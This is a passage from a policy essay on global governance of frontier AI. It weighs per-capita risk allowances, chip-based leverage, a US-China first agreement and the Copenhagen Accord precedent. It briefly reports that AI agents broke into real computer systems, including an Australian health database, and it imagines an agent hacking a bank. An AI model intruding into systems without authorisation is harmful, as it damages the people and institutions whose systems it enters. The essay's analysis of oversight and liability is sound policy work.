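Developing states had another chance to say what they wanted when Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers, AI executives and the heads of AI safety institutes. The timing favoured advocates of limits, because AI agents had recently broken into several real computer systems, including an Australian government database of health statistics.

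Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. He also said that AI models must not advance faster than people's capacity to control their safety. This is a case for pacing, but it does not specify a limit or a way to enforce one.

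The UN did not intend the framework to be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. Gill said many countries cannot test models that others have developed or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. He cited figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

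Incident response teams matter with or without a cap. A cap would lower the chance of a catastrophe, but a hospital network in a poor country would still need someone to restore it after an attack. A government choosing between a response team this year and an allowance under a treaty that might take a decade to negotiate could sensibly prefer the team.

Mottley asked for protections that a buyer or a victim would want. When an interviewer asked, she agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the Barbadian government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She added that being able to stop using a model "has to be a condition of the sale".

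Liability of this kind and the sale of allowances would both make developers pay for risk, but the money would go to different people. Under liability, a developer pays whoever its system has harmed, after the harm occurs, whereas under population shares it pays in advance and nearly all the money goes to populous countries. If an agent then hacked the Barbadian bank, its developer might already have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to India and nothing to Barbados. Allowances have a clear advantage for catastrophic risks, because a company that causes a global disaster may be unable to pay the damages, and there may be no court left to order them.

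The participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country access to a basic amount of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. A small state could then train a model in a local language or test a foreign one without building its own data centre. The UN's scientific panel had just published a brief on the value of such tests. Existing models are often less accurate, and can be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

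A GPU pool would give countries AI capability directly, whereas an allowance would only permit them to develop it. Work on the scale of these pools might fall below the threshold for a cap on frontier AI, and the countries using them would then not need allowances. But the pools depended on voluntary contributions. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity but did not oblige them to, and the organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome.

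### Support without payment

Some developing states have endorsed controls on frontier AI without asking for money. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. Kenya's president, William Ruto, and South Africa's, Cyril Ramaphosa, were the only African leaders to sign at the launch. Other signatories came from Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, and from Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are wealthy members of the Group of 77. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

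The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. UN members would consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed specified capability thresholds.

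If Kenya and South Africa will support this much without payment, winning their votes may not require letting them sell allowances. Their leaders may support it because they think frontier AI is dangerous. Pakistan also said it took calls for pacing seriously, and its conditions were about fairness and participation.

However, the Call is much weaker than a cap. It sets no maximum for risk or capability, and it contains almost nothing that would be difficult for a country without frontier companies. Kenya would give up very little if a laboratory in California had to test its models more thoroughly, but considerably more if it had to enforce a cap on its own territory. The signatures are good evidence that some developing states would vote for controls, but weak evidence that they would ratify them and even weaker evidence that they would enforce them.

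The Call also offers developing countries something. It says that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and it asks governments to ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These commitments are vague, but they are much closer than an allowance to what speakers in the General Assembly asked for.

India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and DR Congo together have more than a quarter of the world's people, but none was among the first signatories at the launch. An advocate of population shares could point out that the formula would pay most to the countries that still need persuading. But India and Nigeria, which spoke most firmly of the five about their own technological future, seem the least likely to be satisfied with payment for leaving frontier AI to others.

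### Whether shares could pay for capability

A government can sell its allowances and spend the proceeds on things it wants more. Bangladesh would receive about 2.1% of the allowances, in line with its share of the world's population, and could use the income from selling them to train engineers or subsidise access to AI. Neighbouring countries could put part of their income into a regional GPU pool. The pool would then have a source of funds set by treaty, whereas the Bridgetown proposal relies on donors.

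Developing states do want money, even if they did not ask for it in exchange for forgoing risk. In its address, Nigeria complains that debt payments crowd out spending on education, health and infrastructure, and it calls for cheaper loans. On climate change, it says that finance should rest on "equity and shared responsibility rather than charity" and reach countries through predictable mechanisms. Allowances would fit this description better than the proposed AI fund, since nobody would have to donate them. But in the same passage Nigeria asks for technology transfer, capacity building and climate finance, not tradable emission rights. It apparently did not see a market in entitlements as the natural way to meet its demand for equity, even on climate change, the issue for which environmentalists invented the idea.

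Money alone cannot buy AI capability. A country also needs reliable electricity, engineers who do not leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and an exporter willing to sell it advanced chips. Enforcing a cap might make those chips harder to obtain, because it would require tracking where they went. A treaty could address this by guaranteeing members a supply of monitored chips as well as allowances, and the guarantee might win more support than the allowances.

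With nearly 18% of the world's people, India would hold more than four times as many allowances as the United States, and it could instead keep them for its own companies. Population shares would then protect the right that Jaishankar claimed, at least up to the limit of India's share. They would also address Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping more convincingly than a promise of access, because the frontier powers could not claim the whole cap. This argument is strongest for India, which has a large technology industry. DR Congo could also keep its allowances, but it would not have a frontier project to use them on for a long time.

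Populous states could gain some influence over the pace of AI by keeping their allowances. If India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and DR Congo left all of theirs unused, developers elsewhere could create only about 73% of the risk the cap permits. But the five governments would forgo all the income from sales, and a government struggling with its debts would be under heavy pressure to sell. Small countries such as Barbados would have no such influence.

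No request for per-capita entitlements to AI risk appears in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, in the AI paragraphs of Nigeria's address, in the Call for Control, or in the reports on Bridgetown. This is only moderate evidence that developing states have other priorities, because nobody had offered them such shares and governments usually ask for things already under discussion, such as a fund or technology transfer. Agarwal and Narain's proposal for equal shares of the atmosphere reached the Kyoto negotiations six years later, and a similar campaign could change what governments ask for on AI.

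Allowances would be harder to turn into the say that Dar, Lamola and Mottley wanted. Dividing a cap by population settles who may sell permission to whom, but not how high the cap should be, who measures the risk or what happens to a country that breaks the rules. A treaty could also give every member a vote on these matters, which would come much closer to what the three asked for. But the frontier powers would then have to let other states help decide how fast their companies may develop AI, and the United States had already told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

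## The case that the leading AI powers must agree first

A global cap would restrain most frontier AI development if only the United States and China agreed to it, but almost none if every developing country backed it and those two refused. For this reason, several proposals for AI treaties would have the leading powers agree first, then bring in other countries through pressure or access to advanced chips rather than payments for allowances.

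The supply of chips is also concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group tracks to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments can therefore decide which countries get the chips that frontier AI requires.

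Those governments could threaten other states instead of paying them. In the treaty models, a transfer keeps a state in by raising its payoff inside the agreement. A penalty lowers its payoff outside:

payoff inside + transfer ≥ payoff outside − penalty

In the earlier three-state example, South had $7 billion a year inside the treaty and $11 billion outside it, so it needed a transfer of at least $4 billion to join. A credible threat to withhold chips worth $4 billion a year to South would get it to join without a transfer. North and East would keep $22 billion each, compared with $19 billion after buying South's allowances. South would have $7 billion instead of $13 billion, and its government would probably resent the treaty.

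The threat to withhold chips costs North and East nothing if South gives in, but their chip companies lose sales if South stays out. The threat fails if South can buy from East what North refuses to sell, so the leading powers would have to agree with each other before either could put much pressure on anyone else.

### Spreading the agreement through chips and trade

Finke models an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the compute used to train an AI system. Because the risks threaten all of humanity, Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign. This is an assumption about how governments would behave. Finke also considers a more pessimistic case in which some states with modest AI capability stay out and one of them buys enough chips to catch up.

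An agreement between NATO and China would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make most of the world's advanced processors and memory chips and much of the equipment for producing them. An agreement that used chips as leverage would need all three from the start. None of them is a developing country, which supports the view that the first signatories have to come from outside the developing world.

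Belfield proposes using access to chips as leverage. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether companies and data centres met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The agency would also share AI's benefits, for example by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure.

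Certification might require fairly little of a country without frontier developers, and it would give the country access to chips it already wants. The frontier powers would earn money from selling the chips, whereas under population shares they would have to pay for allowances. Belfield's bargain looks better on both counts. But the suppliers could tighten the standards or refuse certification for political reasons, which is the gatekeeping that Pakistan warned against at the UN.

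The plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, relies more on national governments. Belfield explains that the international body in Trager's plan would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and facilities. One model for Trager's plan is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It has about 40 members and publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, though most of them are not members. But the Task Force has found in its own reviews that countries are much better at passing the required laws than at making them work. This suggests that trade pressure could get countries to ratify an AI cap more easily than it could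 get them to enforce one.

### The American and Chinese positions

This strategy is weakest at its first step. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also rejected any new structure for global governance and invited other countries to share in the technology's benefits. A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" attempts to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Kratsios had already told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

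China sounded more willing. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers using their dominance to pursue "digital hegemony". China also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Press accounts of the speech contain no proposal for a binding limit on AI development. Since the United States had ruled out international controls, China could call for shared governance without saying which limits it would accept for its own companies.

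Russia, another permanent member with a veto, was closer to the American position on this point. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

The United States has been more open to talks with China alone. The two agreed to hold AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred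 term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Finke puts that lead at about seven months. According to the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

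Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the most specific commitment, saying both leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work. The two leaders were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs on the agenda.

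These steps could help later, because a cap would need a trusted channel for reporting accidents and some shared methods for testing models. But none of them limits what a company may develop, and American chip policy was moving in the opposite direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent considered the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States was thus using chips to hold back China, even though it would need China's agreement before it could use chips to bring the rest of the world into a cap.

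### Hosting data centres

If the two powers agreed on a cap, a company could try to avoid it by building in a country outside the cap or, under population shares, by moving to one with unused allowances. The November chip rules suggest that the leading powers could limit this for now. Washington restricted what Chinese organisations can rent abroad by controlling the chips, without first winning the host countries' votes. The hosts' cooperation would still help, because local officials can more easily find out who is really using a data centre.

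This leverage depends on frontier AI continuing to need many scarce chips. Belfield says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Scholefield and colleagues report that treaty proposals already account for better algorithms by revising their compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which the rules apply. The proposed thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Trager and colleagues suggest 10<sup>24</sup>.

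By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. The rate is invented, but it shows the problem. The compute needed to match GPT-4 after *t* years would be

2 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

After three years it would be about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is below Trager's threshold. At the same rate, and if computing prices stayed constant, a capability that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $12 million after four years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more data centres in more countries under the rules, so hosting could grow from a minor problem at the start of a cap into its largest one.

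### Using downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. A later cap on development would not remove those copies. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a country can use one without a frontier data centre.

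The leading powers could still prevent much of the danger by controlling what their own companies release. Developing states would have good reason to object, because downloadable models are among the cheapest ways for them to obtain AI capability. A ban on releasing new ones would hurt countries that otherwise lose little under a cap. China's call for more open-source cooperation would be popular with these countries for the same reason, and China would have to abandon part of it to accept such a ban.

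As computing gets cheaper, people will be able to run and modify more dangerous models on ordinary equipment. Police and regulators in the countries where they live would have to do much of the work of stopping them. A government that saw the cap as a foreign attempt to deny it technology might put little effort into enforcing it.

### Withholding minerals

DR Congo produces most of the world's mined cobalt, and at the UN its government linked AI infrastructure to the country's minerals. China has shown how useful minerals can be in a negotiation. It suspended its export controls on rare earths as part of the trade truce that followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in October 2025, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

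Cobalt gives DR Congo much less power over AI. Battery makers use far more of it than chipmakers do, so an export ban would mainly hurt battery makers, Congolese miners and the government's own tax revenue. A ban also could not directly undermine a cap, because it could affect AI only by making computing hardware scarcer, which would slow development. The government could still threaten a ban to get a larger share of the income from allowances. That threat will weaken as each unit of AI capability needs less hardware, and therefore less cobalt, unless demand for AI grows even faster.

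### Withholding votes

Two countries can sign a treaty without asking the General Assembly, and the Assembly's votes have done little to change the US position. American diplomats opposed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance at a Security Council debate the day before its launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The UN launched it anyway, and a year later Kratsios was still rejecting global governance of AI.

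Votes would matter if the leading powers wanted to bind countries that refused to sign. The Security Council can do this, but a resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto. Seven of the ten elected seats go to Africa, Asia and Latin America. If all seven abstained, a resolution could get at most eight votes and would fail, even if all five permanent members supported it. Richer countries such as Japan sometimes hold one of these seats, so developing states could not always count on blocking a resolution this way.

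They could also deny the cap legitimacy. The Stimson Center points out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. A cap written by two or three of those members would be open to the same criticism, and officials in other countries might do only the minimum to carry it out. Falling costs make those officials' willing cooperation more valuable, without giving anyone more votes.

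### The support needed at each stage

A first agreement between the United States and China would not strictly need developing states to vote for it, ratify it or enforce it, so the argument that the leading powers should agree first is convincing on this point. Population shares would not remove the American objection to global controls and would probably strengthen it, because American companies would have to pay other countries for permission to develop AI.

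Ratification becomes necessary when developers start looking for sites abroad. The countries that must join then are those that could host a frontier data centre within a year or so, and population is a poor guide to which ones could. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have both attracted large data centres, but together they have only about 0.6% of the world's people and would receive the same share of allowances. Access to chips would probably matter more to them than the allowances. Votes are also most useful around this time, if the leading powers want the Security Council to extend the rules to countries that have not ratified.

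Most of the world's governments need to enforce the cap only in the last stage, when a dangerous model needs only a modest data centre or chips that a country already owns. Threatening to cut off new chips is then much less effective. Regular income from allowances, conditional on inspections, could give governments a continuing reason to cooperate, including those of populous countries that had no part in the original deal. Meyer's gradual convergence would fit this sequence if allowances moved towards equal shares per person as the compute needed for dangerous AI fell. Developing states would then have to accept a cap designed by the United States and China in return for a promise of later payment.

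## The case that the shares would be seen as buying acquiescence

Critics in developing countries could call that promise a bribe. The United States and China, whose companies create most of the danger, would decide how much of it everyone must live with. Other governments would then be paid to accept a cap that they had not shaped and that nobody had persuaded them was safe.

The charge could do damage even if it is unfair, because a president who signs such a treaty has to defend it at home. The opposition can say in one sentence that the president sold the country's safety to foreign companies.

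Nobody seems to have criticized per-capita AI allowances as buying acquiescence, because nobody has offered them, but writers on AI governance have made similar criticisms of related ideas. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare sharing AI's benefits to foreign aid, which donors use to win influence, and warn that benefit-sharing may reproduce dependency. They add that earlier schemes seldom changed who held power. For example, poorer countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually don't benefit from the resulting products.

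*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) objects to the limits themselves, arguing that a pause in AI development, or an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would "cement the power of large rich-world incumbents". It cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, of which two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. Someone who already sees AI rules this way would probably suspect the motives behind any money that came with a cap.

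### When a share is a token

A token share is too small, restricted or uncertain to change what its holder can do or earn. Even at $100 million per allowance, Barbados's 0.03 allowances would earn it only about $3 million a year, which is clearly not fair compensation for the risk of a global catastrophe. Critics would conclude that the frontier powers were buying Barbados's signature at a low price.

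A larger share can also be a token gesture if its holder cannot use it. DR Congo could only sell its allowances, mostly to companies in the countries that had designed the cap. India could use its allowances for its own models, so there they would look more like a right than a payment.

The charge that the shares buy acquiescence is most serious when the states holding them have no influence over the cap. If the frontier powers raised the cap whenever it became inconvenient, a state without a vote could not stop them. Raising the payment would not answer this complaint and might make it worse, because a large sum for a government with no say looks more like a bribe than a small one does.

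### The Copenhagen Accord

The closest precedent is the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. In its last hours, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short, nonbinding agreement called the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and let each country choose its own emissions target. It also promised developing countries $10 billion a year from 2010 to 2012, and up to $100 billion a year by 2020.

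Tuvalu, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, wanted warming limited to 1.5°C. Its prime minister, Apisai Ielemia, addressed the conference on 16 December, and Climate Pasifika's *Tuvalu@COP15* (2009) published his speech under the heading "No short term finance can buy our long term future". When the Accord appeared, Tuvalu's chief negotiator, Ian Fry, said the $100 billion promise looked like "pieces of silver to betray our people and our future", a reference to the thirty pieces Judas took for betraying Jesus. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Fry also thought it disrespectful of the United States to announce a deal before other countries had a chance to consider it.

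Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the Group of 77, made the same complaint about procedure. "A deal cannot be imposed," he told journalists, according to The Hindu. He also called the Accord "a suicide pact, an incineration pact" that Africa was being asked to sign, and likened the values behind it to those behind the Holocaust. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan climate negotiator 'Holocaust' remarks prompt angry response* (2009) describes the reaction to that comparison, which distracted from his point about consent. The conference works by consensus, so a handful of objectors could stop it from adopting the Accord, and it only took note of the document.

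The United States then tried to persuade countries to endorse the Accord individually. In April 2010 the journalist Juliet Eilperin reported that the State Department had decided to deny $3 million in climate aid to Bolivia and $2.5 million to Ecuador, both opponents of the Accord. Congress still had to approve the decision. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, said that the money would generally go to countries interested in joining the Accord, but that this test was "not categorical". Doyle and Wynn of Reuters pointed out that nothing in the Accord's text reserved aid for countries that endorsed it.

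Bolivia's chief negotiator, Pablo Solón, called the cut a punishment. Ecuador's ambassador to the UN, María Fernanda Espinosa, called it extortion. *Dignidad y dinero*, on woborders.blog, records her counter-offer that Ecuador would give the United States $2.5 million if it signed the Kyoto Protocol.

Other governments described similar pressure in private. Vidal's *Threat to countries refusing Copenhagen accord* quotes a senior African diplomat who said that the European Union, Britain, France and the United States had made it clear that countries would suffer if they did not back the Accord. The diplomat also said that "nothing was written down". McMahon's *U.S. puts hammer lock on Copenhagen balkers* reports that a G77 negotiator, Bernarditas de Castro Muller, said very many of the group's members were hearing that they would get no money unless they signed.

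Leaked American cables later showed that the bargaining went both ways. Common Dreams' *WikiLeaks cables reveal how US manipulated climate accord* (2010), a reprint of a Guardian article, describes a meeting at which the Maldives' ambassador-designate asked for "tangible assistance" and mentioned projects worth about $50 million. He said other countries would then see the advantages of compliance. The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, thought that small island states "could be our best allies" because they needed money. Stern complained in the cables that vulnerable countries asked for money and then alleged bribery, according to domain-b's *Wikileaks casts shadow over Cancun climate conference* (2010).

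Stern had a point, and despite the charge, by December 2010 about 140 countries had endorsed the Accord or said they would. But endorsing it was a much smaller commitment than enforcing an AI cap would be, since countries chose their own targets and nobody could hold them to those.

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, donors first provided the promised $100 billion in a single year in 2022, two years after the deadline, and much of the public finance came as loans. Within weeks of the conference, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had complained that the United States was not honouring President Barack Obama's assurance about the money. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Where's the Money?* describes a growing fear among developing countries that "an elite club of countries" would take permanent control of the climate talks. Developing countries would have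 reason to fear the same if Washington and Beijing agreed a cap between themselves.

### Paying a debt and buying consent

The two sides at Copenhagen disagreed about whether the money was an entitlement. The countries most threatened by climate change saw it as "a right, not a reward", in Common Dreams' words. Karl Falkenberg, a senior European Commission official, said it was "not money for free" and signalled that countries that did not fully support the Accord might not qualify.

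Robert Nozick's distinction between offers and threats helps clarify this disagreement. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), he compared a proposal with a baseline. An offer would leave the recipient better off than the baseline, and a threat would leave them worse off. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morality requires, and sometimes these differ. Suppose a politician owes a shopkeeper $100, never pays his debts, and says he will pay this one if she votes for him. This is an offer compared with what she expected, but a threat to keep her money compared with what she is entitled to.

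Whether population shares amount to buying consent therefore depends on whether people have a claim to them before any treaty exists, and whether a state must sign the treaty to receive them.

| | The treaty pays every state | The treaty pays only states that sign |
|---|---|---|
| **People already have a claim to the share** | The frontier powers settle a debt | The frontier powers hold back a debt to get a signature |
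| **People have no prior claim** | The frontier powers make a gift | The frontier powers buy consent, at a fair or unfair price |

If the shares already belong to each country's people, paying only signatories makes the frontier powers look worse, because they would be withholding that money from any state that refused the cap. Ecuador made this complaint when it spoke of extortion.

Agarwal and Narain could argue fairly easily for a prior claim to the atmosphere because it existed before any treaty, whereas risk allowances exist only because a treaty creates them. But the danger from AI also precedes the treaty, and a disaster that killed everyone would threaten each person equally. An equal payment per person would match that exposure quite well.

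But a claim not to be endangered is most naturally understood as a right to refuse the danger, and money is a poor substitute for that right. It is also doubtful that a government has the right to sell its citizens' exposure to catastrophe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology would support some payment, but it doesn't show that the amount should be an equal share of a cap. So the prior claim is plausible, but it is much easier to dispute than the claim to the atmosphere, and the frontier powers would certainly dispute it.

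If developing countries have no prior claim to the shares, the shares are an offer, and an offer can be exploitative. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides, and both can fully consent to it, yet it can still exploit one of them if the terms are unfair. For example, a rescuer who charges a drowning man his life savings exploits him, even though the man is better off than if he had drowned.

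The earlier three-state example shows how this could happen under equal shares. The treaty gives the three states $10 billion a year more in total than the sum of what each would get by staying out. When South earns $6 billion from its allowances, it gains only $2 billion of that, while North and East gain $4 billion each. South therefore gets 20% of the gain with 60% of the people. For its gain to match its share of the population, it would have to earn $10 billion, which means a price of about $167 million per allowance. Equal shares of the allowances don't guarantee equal shares of the gain, because the gain also depends on the allowance price, which South does not control.

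Medical ethicists have the opposite worry, that a payment can be too large. The Belmont Report, the 1979 American guidelines on research with human subjects, warns against using excessive or improper rewards to get people to take part. A poor volunteer who badly needs the money may ignore the danger, and a finance minister facing a debt payment might likewise ignore the risks of a treaty that offers shares.

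The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has replied that generous payment is harmful only if it draws people into something unreasonably risky. A review board should forbid a study of that kind whatever it pays, and if the study is reasonable, the volunteer loses nothing by being paid well. By this reasoning, the size of the allowances matters less than the level of the cap. A large payment does no harm if the cap is strict enough that a well-informed government would accept it anyway, but if the cap is too loose, paying more makes it easier to get governments to accept a danger they should refuse. However, there is no review board for AI with the power to reject the cap, and the states that want to develop frontier AI would set it themselves.

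### Experiments on payment and consent

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss residents near a proposed nuclear waste storage site. They asked whether people would accept the facility, then asked again supposing that parliament would compensate every resident. Of 305 people, 50.8% accepted the site without payment and 24.6% with payment. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), which recounts the economists' 1997 paper, notes that the amount made no difference.

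The usual explanation is that money crowds out civic duty. A resident who would have accepted the site because the country needed one starts to consider whether the payment is large enough. Another possible explanation is that compensation makes people suspect the site is more dangerous than officials admit. Both could apply to an AI cap. Kenya and South Africa have endorsed controls on frontier AI without payment, and an offer of money could make their support look bought. A government that had believed the cap was safe might also wonder why the frontier powers were offering billions for its acceptance.

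The Swiss respondents, however, were deciding whether to accept a danger for their own country's benefit. A Kenyan would be accepting one mostly for the benefit of companies abroad, and so would feel less civic duty for payment to crowd out. Payment might then do less harm, or even seem the least the companies could do.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested payment in a much more bitter dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, presenting each person with a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise, such as giving up the West Bank, sovereignty over East Jerusalem or the right of refugees to return. A randomly chosen third saw only the compromise. Another third saw it with an added benefit, such as $1 billion a year for 100 years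 or $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. The rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side, such as an apology.

The researchers had also asked whether people would ever give up the disputed thing, however great the benefit to their people. Those who said never were treating it as a sacred value. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees. Adding money to the deal made them angrier and increased their support for violent opposition to it. Among the other settlers and students, who disliked the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred, money reduced opposition, as an economist would expect.

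Symbolic concessions softened opposition where money had failed to. Among students who held the issue sacred, a concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Participants were no more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

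Very few people today see an AI cap the way a refugee sees a lost home, so most of the public in developing countries would probably respond to money like the participants who did not hold the issue sacred. That could change. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran reporting the same backlash over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. If Indians came to see building their own AI as a national right of this kind, offering them money to give it up would turn them against the treaty. Jaishankar already speaks of a right, though he has not said that India would refuse to trade it.

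### Public opinion on equal shares

No survey seems to have asked people how they would divide an AI risk cap, but there is good evidence on carbon. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analysed a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, which asked how countries should divide a global carbon budget into tradable shares. Division by population was the most popular rule. Among people who were not indifferent, at least 84% supported it in every country, including 91% in India, 93% in South Africa, 94% in Indonesia and 87% in the United States. Division by current emissions, the equivalent of grandfathering, was the least popular rule everywhere.

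These answers make it less likely that people in developing countries would see the population rule itself as a trick. But the survey had no question about a limit that foreign governments had set and were paying them to accept. It also covered no low-income countries, and South Africa was the only African country included.

Support in rich countries falls when people learn what they would pay. Fabre and colleagues found that a global carbon tax that paid everyone an equal income was 28 percentage points less popular in high-income countries than tradable national shares, although the two could have the same effect on incomes. Only the question about the tax stated its cost. In a later survey, they explained the costs of a scheme with equal shares, and 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans still supported it.

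*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a survey of 12,001 people in 11 countries. Between 65% and 68% of those with an opinion accepted a carbon cap with equal emission rights per person, depending on how many other countries took part. Most respondents agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought rich countries had a historical responsibility to help. Voters in the paying countries might therefore support the transfers and still see them as generosity. If politicians described the transfers that way, recipients would find the bribery charge more believable.

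### From citizens to governments

A government may accept money that its citizens would be ashamed to accept. Officials can negotiate in private and spread the income across a budget, and they seldom have to answer yes or no to a question of personal conscience. The Maldives asked for money within weeks of the Copenhagen climate summit. Bolivia refused to change its position, and Solón called it "a country with dignity and sovereignty", but even there a leading newspaper published an opinion piece urging the government to be more diplomatic because poor people could not afford speeches.

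But leaders depend on people who may feel strongly. Ginges and colleagues point out that Hamas beat its rival Fatah by only 44% to 41% in the 2006 Palestinian election, so a shift of a few points could have changed the result. If payment made a small, angry minority more active, a leader in a close race might refuse a treaty that most voters would have tolerated. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the conflict to compare their answers with those of their constituents.

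Broad approval is a weaker guide. Fabre found that people in rich countries rarely mention global inequality when asked open questions about their concerns, and that most underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support a global climate scheme. Politicians can ignore a policy that people would accept but do not think about. The experiments and surveys are therefore more useful for judging how much opposition a deal would face at home than for predicting whether a government would sign it.

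### What a fixed formula would change

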